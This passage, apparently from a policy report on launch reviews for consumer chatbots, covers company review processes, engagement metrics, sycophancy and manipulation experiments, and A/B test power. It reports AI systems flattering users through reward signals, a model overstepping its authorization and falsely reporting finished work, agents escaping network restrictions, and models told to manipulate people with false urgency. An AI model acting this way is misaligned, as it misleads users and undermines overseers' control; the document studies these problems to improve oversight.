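One Microsoft review starts with how people will use a system. The company's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook published in 2022, requires teams to report any planned system that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI then examines the case and can attach conditions. After one such review, Microsoft released Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a real person's voice, only to approved customers for approved uses.

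Microsoft's trigger includes psychological injury, so a companion chatbot could come under review even if it has no dangerous technical skills. This makes Microsoft's rule the most useful of the five for the harms discussed here, although it still depends on a product team recognising the risk and reporting it.

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the tests. The trial was small, but the approval came too late to protect the people in it.

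### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta changes its apps so often that human reviewers struggle to examine everything. In May 2025 NPR reported, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks and requirements to meet before launch. Internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

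Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human experts for new or complex issues. Its case is reasonable because much of what reviewers see is routine, software applies the same rule every time, and reviewers who spend their days approving minor changes, such as button colours, have less time to assess a new chatbot. Google's launch engineers had also found that people avoid a process they consider too slow.

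In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the US privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue against using an AI system to assess product risks. They say that such a system repeats patterns from its training, whereas a risk assessment is supposed to find problems that nobody has seen before. If Meta trained the system on its own past decisions, it would also learn to approve the kinds of product that had already caused harm. They did not establish that Meta had trained it this way. A system that only applied fixed rules would not learn from past decisions, but it could still miss an unfamiliar risk.

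Deciding which changes are low-risk is the most difficult part, because it happens before anyone has examined them closely. A form could easily have classed HH as a minor change to personality. Companies can check these decisions by having people review a random sample of the changes classed as low-risk. If software approves 2,000 changes a month, and reviewers find that 3 out of a sample of 100 needed human attention, then about 60 a month probably need it and don't get it. The estimate would be rough, but it would show whether the problem was large enough to justify changing the form.

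Human approval is no guarantee either. Even approval from every department does little to protect users if no department has to consider them. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji report that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children. They add that Meta's framework for high-risk AI does not mention harm to children or to users' mental health.

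### Who should sit on a review?

A useful review includes people who can question each other's evidence. The table lists suggested reviewers for a consumer chatbot. In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles, but someone other than the person proposing the launch should handle safety.

| Function | What it contributes | A question it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The purpose of the change and the case for launching it | Who benefits, and what would a two-week delay cost them? |
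| Safety | Behaviour tests and red teaming | Which harmful behaviour could these tests have missed? |
| Data science | Design and analysis of the A/B test | Was the test large and long enough to detect the harm? |
| Clinical | Knowledge of how illness and crisis appear in conversation | How might this reply affect someone with mania or suicidal thoughts? |
| Legal and privacy | Duties concerning data, children and advertising claims | What have we promised users and regulators? |
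| Engineering | Rollout controls and a working fallback | How quickly can we withdraw this, and what would we restore? |
| User support | Complaints and incident reports | What are people already telling us? |

A launch decision can require expertise that no single reviewer has. Suppose a team proposes a warmer voice for its chatbot, and people in the A/B test return 3 percent more often. The product manager presents this as evidence that they like the voice. A data scientist can check whether the increase comes from many people returning slightly more often or from a few who now talk all night. If it comes from a few, a clinician can read some of their conversations, with proper privacy protection, and judge whether they seem to be in trouble. An engineer can say whether the team could switch off the new voice only for late-night sessions.

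Letting each function block a release over the harms it is qualified to judge is better than giving every member a veto, which would halt most launches. A clinician, for example, could stop a release over replies to suicidal users, but not over the price of a subscription. An executive could overrule the clinician only by signing a written acceptance of the risk. Reviewers should also record minority objections so that the company can later tell whether a failure was unforeseeable or somebody had warned about it.

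### The dispute over GPT-4o's testing time

Even a well-designed review can fail if the launch date is already fixed. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week before its launch in May 2024. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

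OpenAI has also described a longer period of testing. It stated in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers had worked on GPT-4o, with access to various versions for several months before release.

Both accounts can be true. The red teamers worked partly on unfinished versions, while the employees complained about the company's own tests for catastrophic risk, which staff had to complete on a nearly final model. Months of early red teaming can reveal weaknesses for engineers to fix, but they cannot confirm that the finished model is safe. Reviewers should therefore ask how long the team has tested the exact version it wants to release, and what would happen to the launch date if a test failed on the last day. If nobody has an answer, the company has probably already decided to launch on that date whatever the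 tests show.

### Releases that companies held back

OpenAI has delayed releases when it had stronger reasons to worry about severe harm. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* described this as the second delay in four weeks and quoted the company as wanting more safety tests. OpenAI released the model that August. The delay made particular sense because OpenAI could not roll back the model once people had downloaded it.

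Astra was a harder test of the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on the model because its hacking ability might have reached Critical, the framework's highest threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

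OpenAI released Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would receive it first and paying ChatGPT users within days, while only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI thus combined a delay with a restricted release. The 2025 framework had required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the revision only two weeks before the designation.

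OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September because the model overstepped its authorization and reported poorly to users. These are problems with behaviour, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework measure capability. The two are connected, because a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous if it can also break into computer systems. The framework lists following instructions and showing few signs of deception among the ways to argue that a model with that capability is safe.

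The decision is the closest public example of an everyday fault stopping a model, since false reports of finished work affect ordinary users whatever else the model can do. Flattery or emotional reliance might not have had the same effect, because OpenAI was dealing with agents that had recently escaped its controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, says the company had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got around its network restrictions on 20 September.

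In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT after staff and advisers raised safety concerns, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Concern about users' mental health contributed to the decision, but OpenAI was also moving away from riskier consumer products, so it is hard to say how much the safety concerns mattered on their own.

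### Earlier gates and outside assessors

OpenAI now wants some reviews long before launch. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal it has yet to reach. Earlier review would also suit chatbot behaviour. HH became flattering during training, and a team that checks for sycophancy at that stage can change a reward signal without arguing about a launch date.

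In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, these outside organisations can examine unreleased models and training data, and talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Their initial work mostly concerns whether models act against their developers' intentions during training and internal use. Transluce will also look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, so its work may come closer to covering the behaviour that ordinary users see.

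The assessors can make a bad decision harder to hide, but OpenAI still makes the decision. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that they had less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Apollo's terms show how much independence an assessor can have. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

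## What should a review ask about engagement and satisfaction metrics?

Launch reviewers usually have A/B test results, mostly on engagement and satisfaction. Good results may mean that an update is useful, or that it flatters people or makes the chatbot harder to leave. The totals can look the same in either case.

### How a metric changes a chatbot

A metric can affect a chatbot during training, when the company picks a version to launch, and when managers set targets.

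A metric used as a reward signal in training can encourage unintended behaviour. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, warn of "social reward hacking", in which a model flatters or mirrors people to win better ratings. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal helped to produce HH. According to Dr. Web's German article *OpenAI in der Krise*, a memo that Sam Altman sent to staff in December 2025 listed better use of user signals as one of his priorities. Reviewers need to know whether that means fixing the answers people complain about or training on approval again.

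A company that never trains on engagement can still select for it. Suppose engineers build six versions of an update that differ slightly in warmth and launch the one with the highest return rate, a process similar to the one that selected HH. If warmth brings people back, the warmest version will often win. If the engineers repeat this every month for a year, the chatbot could become much warmer without anyone deciding to make it so.

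Even earlier, targets influence what a team builds. A team that has to raise daily use will look for features that raise it, and may never build one that helps people log off. Reviewers don't see the projects a team dropped, so they should ask what its targets are.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, a company can truthfully say that it doesn't train its model to keep people talking and still use return rate to choose every release.

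### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

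The company calls its aim "healthy engagement", but it did not explain in the August statement how it would tell healthy return visits from unhealthy ones. A return rate alone cannot do this, because someone who comes back every evening to practise Spanish and someone who comes back because they have stopped seeing their friends both count as daily users.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

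A team could meet that goal in harmless ways, such as making the chatbot faster or launching it in more languages. Some of OpenAI's later priorities were of this kind. When Altman raised the alarm to "code red" in December, he asked for improvements in speed, reliability, personalisation and the range of questions ChatGPT could answer (Jacobs, *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*). But a target for daily users counts every extra user equally, whatever brought them back. Turley had also blamed the safer chatbot's failure to connect, so making it warmer again was an obvious way to reach the target.

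OpenAI has since changed its main business metric. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, describes a December 2026 memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to staff as the company prepared to go public. "Time-discounted revenue" would replace user numbers as the most important measure. This is expected future income converted to its value today, so money counts for less the later it arrives. Brockman called weekly users a proxy that still had to be turned into revenue, and asked employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before going ahead with it.

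It is hard to say whether this is better for users. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, and long conversations cost OpenAI more to run, so a revenue target could weaken the incentive to keep people talking. But only about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users subscribe. OpenAI also says its advertising business is growing quickly, and advertising usually earns more when people stay longer. Even subscription revenue could reward dependence, because a person who depends on a chatbot is unlikely to cancel.

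Brockman wanted most projects to look ahead over short periods, such as six months. He also told staff to resist any pressure that got in the way of OpenAI's mission. But dependence can take longer than six months to harm someone, and longer still to affect revenue. A reviewer at a company with this kind of target should ask whether the forecast counts people who might leave, complain or sue two years later.

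### The case for counting visits

Return rates are informative because people can easily leave a chatbot that gives them bad answers and switch to a rival. Companies can also measure returns quickly, for millions of people, without relying on self-reports. If the return rate falls by 3 percent after an update, something may well be broken. Without such figures, product teams would have to rely on their own taste.

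Ignoring engagement could also harm users. Some people found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. If a company makes its chatbot safer but much less pleasant, the people it most wants to protect may move to a less careful competitor.

Heavy use can also be worthwhile for someone with few other sources of support. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Other users said they had come to depend on the chatbot's validation, and some compared this to addiction. By a rough keyword count, about 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned addiction. People who post on such a forum are not typical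 users, but the two groups might look identical in a company's figures, as frequent users who rate the chatbot highly.

Counting visits makes the most sense when people can check an answer for themselves. A programmer whose code runs has good reason to return. Visits are a weaker measure for personal advice, because someone asking whether to leave a partner often can't tell a good answer from a pleasant one.

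### Do people prefer advice that is good for them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this for arguments and other personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people each read one of four disputes from Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the writer, then read a randomly chosen AI reply that either took the writer's side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to support the user or to disagree.

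People who received the supportive replies were more convinced that they were in the right. Their average rating was 62 percent higher than the other group's in the first experiment and 25 percent higher in the second. They were also 28 percent less willing to apologise or make amends in the first experiment and 10 percent less willing in the second. Yet in both experiments they rated the quality of the replies about 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13 percent higher. A company running this as an ordinary A/B test would have seen only the last two results and launched the supportive version.

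The peer-reviewed version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

The live experiment used a harsh comparison, however, because Cheng and colleagues told the disagreeing model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from people's reaction to criticism, and a company would be unlikely to launch a chatbot that condemned everyone. No one had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured whether people said they would return, which is weaker evidence than an actual return.

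Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Across five studies with 3,075 people, they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking a side. Two of the studies also included a chatbot that challenged the user.

The first study, with 228 people, confirmed that people mainly look to friends and family for understanding and reassurance, and less to AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots, and those who used the sycophantic one felt that it gave them more understanding and reassurance. In the third, 592 people had a similar conversation and then thought about raising the same problem with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort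 to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

In the fourth study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People in the sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better afterwards. By the end they were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group.

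In the last study, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without being told which was which, then picked the one they wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

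These effects were modest. The difference in social satisfaction was 0.19 of a point, on a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, and their mood was no worse than the neutral group's. The researchers had also picked topics on which uncritical support might do harm. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who had a neutral conversation. This suggests that the critical chatbot may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

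Still, the three-week trial shows how a company could be misled. The sycophantic version scored better on most of the questions about the conversations themselves, such as whether people felt understood and found the chatbot helpful. The bad result appeared only because the researchers also asked about life outside the chatbot. Also, 45 percent of people in the choice study preferred one of the other styles, so a company that launches the A/B winner as everybody's default overrides their preference.

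### Does heavy use make people worse off?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavier use. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

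People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end and socialised less with other people. They also showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. These links remained after the researchers accounted for people's earlier scores.

The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, even if the chatbot did them no harm or helped a little. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary of the research, describes the correlations as "not causal". On average, people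 became slightly less lonely during the month, but because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the reason.

Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot, so comparing the types gives better evidence of cause and effect. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 percent more than the 4.4 minutes for people limited to text. Yet the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. A design can therefore increase use without making people worse off, at least over four weeks and at these low levels of use.

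Reviewers should investigate a rise in heavy use, without assuming it proves harm or dismissing it because the evidence of harm is only correlational.

In a companion study, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Emotional conversations were rare overall but made up a large share of use for a small group of the heaviest voice users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warned that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

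### How many users does a test need?

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. If an update raised the rate by half, to 0.225 percent, it would affect another 600,000 people, but an A/B test might easily fail to detect the increase.

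The chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is called its power. A power of 80 percent is a common minimum, and it means that the test would still miss the effect one time in five. For a test with 10,000 users on each version, a data scientist can estimate the power in four steps:

1. **Work out the expected cases.** The old version should have 10,000 × 0.0015 = 15 cases, and the new one 22.5. The expected gap is 7.5.
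2. **Estimate the variation due to chance.** For rare events, the gap between two counts typically varies by about the square root of their total. Here that is √(15 + 22.5), or about 6.1 cases.
3. **Set the bar for a significant result.** By the usual 5 percent standard, the gap must be at least 1.96 times the chance variation, or about 12 cases.
4. **Compare the expected gap with the bar.** The gap of 7.5 falls short by 4.5 cases, or 0.73 times the chance variation. Luck would push the result over the bar only about 23 percent of the time.

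With ten times as many users, the expected gap grows tenfold, to 75 cases. Chance variation grows only by the square root of ten, to about 19 cases, so the expected gap is well above the significance threshold and the power is about 97 percent.

This assumes the company can identify attachment perfectly. In practice it would use a classifier to read conversations and flag possible cases. Suppose the classifier finds every real case but also wrongly flags 1 percent of unaffected users. With 100,000 users per version, it would add almost 1,000 false cases to each version's count.

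| | 10,000 users per version | 100,000 users per version | 100,000 users, with 1 percent wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cases, old version | 15 | 150 | 1,149 |
| Expected cases, new version | 22.5 | 225 | 1,223 |
| Expected gap | 7.5 | 75 | 74 |
| Typical chance variation | 6.1 | 19 | 48 |
| Gap needed for significance | 12 | 38 | 95 |
| Power | 23 percent | 97 percent | 33 percent |

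The false cases barely change the gap, but they more than double the chance variation, so the power drops to about 33 percent. To reach 80 percent power, the company would need about 52,000 users per version with a perfect classifier and about 330,000 with this one.

Classifier errors can also make two versions seem to differ when they don't. In one method, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier. They noted that this produces more false positives in long conversations. If each message has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, a 10-message conversation has about a 1 percent chance and a 15-message conversation about 1.5 percent. An update that only made conversations 50 percent longer would seem to increase attachment by about 50 percent. Before relying on the classifier, reviewers should ask clinicians to check a sample of its results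 from both versions, with proper privacy protection.

Teams often mistake "no significant difference" in a small test for evidence of safety. Suppose the test with 10,000 users per version finds 15 cases on the old version and 20 on the new one. The difference isn't significant, but the results are compatible with anything from about 7 fewer cases to 17 more, and 17 more would be over twice the old rate. A reviewer should therefore ask how large an increase the test can't rule out.

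A company can also require less evidence before it investigates a possible harm. The usual standard keeps false alarms rare, which makes sense when a team wants to claim that an update is better. In a safety check, a false alarm may take only a few days to investigate. If the company looks only for increases in harm and accepts false alarms on about 20 percent of harmless updates, the power of the smaller test rises from 23 to about 65 percent.

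### Guardrail metrics and their limits

Before the test begins, the team should write down each guardrail metric, the largest increase in harm it will accept and the name of the person who can grant an exception.

A guardrail should not measure the same thing as the main metric. Thumbs-down ratings, for example, offer little protection against flattery. A team should also keep the number of guardrails small, because staff who see constant alarms soon learn to explain them away. If a harmless update is checked against 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will go off.

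Reviewers can look separately at the heaviest users. Phang and colleagues found that signs of dependence were more common among people with very high use, such as the top tenth, and recommended studying specific groups as well as overall figures. A 30-second rise in average daily use could come entirely from one user in a hundred spending another 50 minutes a day.

This comparison can go wrong if the team defines heavy users by what they do during the test. The update may itself turn some people into heavy users, and the two groups would then contain different kinds of people. It is safer to group users by how much they used the chatbot before the test, and to report separately how many became heavy users during it. Each group will still have fewer people than the full test, so rare harms will be even harder to detect.

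Harms that develop slowly take longer to detect. A company can keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months after everyone else has changed, and compare the two groups. But the people in the comparison group miss any improvements, and if the company releases a new model every few weeks, it may learn about a problem only after replacing the model that caused it. People also drop out of long studies. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a bonus for finishing, but almost 16 percent of those with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. If the people who leave are the ones an update has harmed, the results will understate the harm.

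The company can also ask users whether their time was well spent. It should ask both straight after the conversation and a few days later, because a flattering chatbot has an advantage in immediate ratings. The survey could ask whether users did what they came to do, whether they stayed longer than they wanted, and how satisfied they are with their relationships.

Surveys can detect small, widespread changes with far fewer people than counting rare cases requires, because everyone who answers provides information. About 400 completed surveys per version would give 80 percent power to detect a difference as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction. Such a survey would probably miss the few people in serious trouble, so it can't replace offline tests or the search for severe cases.

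Survey answers also depend on who responds. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 replies to a voluntary survey of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The survey appeared only on the website, but the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so many of the people they most wanted to reach may never have seen it. Someone who depends on a chatbot may also sincerely believe that their time on it was well spent. Reviewers should compare survey answers with changes in use, especially among people who say they want to cut back.

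### Questions for the reviewer

The team should answer the questions about training, targets and test size before the A/B test starts, while the plan can still change.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did engineers use engagement or approval as a training reward? | The list of reward signals and their weights, with test results for a version trained without them |
| Which metric picked this version, and would another have picked a different one? | Results for every candidate, including those that lost, on both engagement and harm |
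| What target is the team trying to meet? | The team's written goals, and any bonuses or deadlines tied to them |
| Who accounts for the rise in use? | Changes for light, medium and heavy users, grouped by their use before the test |
| Are people returning because the chatbot helped them? | Rates of completed tasks, the topics people return to, and interviews with some of those who returned more often |
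| Do people still value the conversations later? | A survey of a random sample several days afterwards, with the response rate for each version |
| Could this test have detected an increase in harm that we would refuse to accept? | A power calculation made before the test, using the classifier's real error rate |
| How much extra harm do the results still allow? | The full range of increases compatible with the data, for each guardrail metric |
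| Does the classifier make more mistakes on one version? | Clinicians' judgements of a random sample from both versions, including conversations the classifier did not flag |
| How will we notice harm that takes months to appear? | A comparison group that stays on the old version, a date for checking the results, and a named person who can withdraw the update |

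## What should a review ask about persuasion and manipulation?

Suppose a bank has a chatbot that explains its savings accounts, and after an update 10 percent more people open one. The chatbot may have explained the accounts better, or it may have falsely told people that an offer ended that night. The sales figures would look the same either way, so reviewers have to examine how a chatbot persuades people as well as how often it succeeds.

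### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim, and leaves them able to reject the case. Manipulation gets around people's reasoning or weakens it, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

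Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to someone's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. A chatbot that invents a banking crisis to make someone move their savings causes process harm even if they ignore it, and outcome harm as well if they move the money and lose it. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires actual or likely significant harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues also count failed attempts.

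Launch reviewers also need to consider harm from rational persuasion, which Akbulut and colleagues leave aside. People can lose money after honest advice, and a confident false claim can cost them money whether it is manipulation or an innocent mistake.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

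- **Told to manipulate.** People talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards.** People read cards that also favoured one side, without talking to an AI.

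Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and made two decisions, one of which involved money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a civic group. In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to ask for a financial adviser and whether to stake a small bonus on their plan. In health, they chose between two supplements, and could ask for a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

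The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in an AI group with the odds in the card group. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In finance, 153 of the 435 card readers who began on the opposite side switched to the favoured fund, so the odds of switching were 153 to 282, or 0.54. Among people who talked to the model told to manipulate, 327 of 502 switched, so the odds were 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.4.

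| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Each cell shows the figure for the model told to manipulate, then the figure for the model with only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

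The effects were largest in finance, where about 62 percent of people who talked to the manipulative model staked their bonus, compared with 52 percent of those who read the cards. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. A company that tested only health advice would have badly underestimated how much the same model could influence investment decisions.

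The cards may account for some of the gap between domains. They strengthened the views of 58 percent of eligible people in health but only 17 percent in finance, so the model was compared against a much weaker baseline in finance. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of investing, which would be a benefit. A third AI group, with a chatbot told to give balanced information, would have helped separate the effect of conversation from that of the hidden goal.

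Akbulut and colleagues compare countries using significance tests and a chart of outcome rates, not odds ratios. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or give up money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. American participants donated more often than British ones in the policy experiments.

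These comparisons pooled the AI and card groups, so they do not show how much the AI's own effect varied by country. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate after reading anything. A company planning a launch in India needs to compare the AI group with a control group there.

### Why a gate needs both measurements

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another AI model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model with only a hidden goal.

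Although the first model used these tactics over three times as often, it changed few more minds. Among people who started on the other side, about 49 percent switched after talking to it, compared with 46 percent for the model with only a hidden goal and 31 percent for the cards. People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

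The evidence that propensity does not predict efficacy is weaker than it looks. With about 500 people in each group, the difference in switching is compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of nearly 10 percentage points. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate made the model significantly more effective on three measures, but the researchers did not count tactics in those domains. Efficacy also includes the effect of ordinary arguments, which both models used.

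Even so, neither measurement can safely replace the other. A gate that checked only propensity might pass the model with a hidden goal, which used few of the listed tactics but still changed many minds. If the gate checked only efficacy, a model that bullied people clumsily might pass, even though its attempts are harmful in themselves and might work on people more vulnerable than the participants. An efficacy score also can't show whether people changed their minds because of good evidence or false urgency.

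Engineers can measure propensity offline for every release, but they need to check the judge's accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples and only 57 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones. Measuring efficacy requires human participants. A company would need about 180 people per group, all initially opposed, to detect a gap as large as the one between the cards and the model with a hidden goal. Detecting a five-point gap between two versions of a model would take about 1,600 per group. The larger trial makes sense for new models and for updates that might change how the model argues.

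### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied which changes make a model more persuasive. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as one to appeal to a person's moral values, sometimes did worse than the plain one. Using personal data to tailor the argument added less than a point.

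Extra training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. In one method, a reward model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company that trains a sales chatbot on completed purchases is doing something similar.

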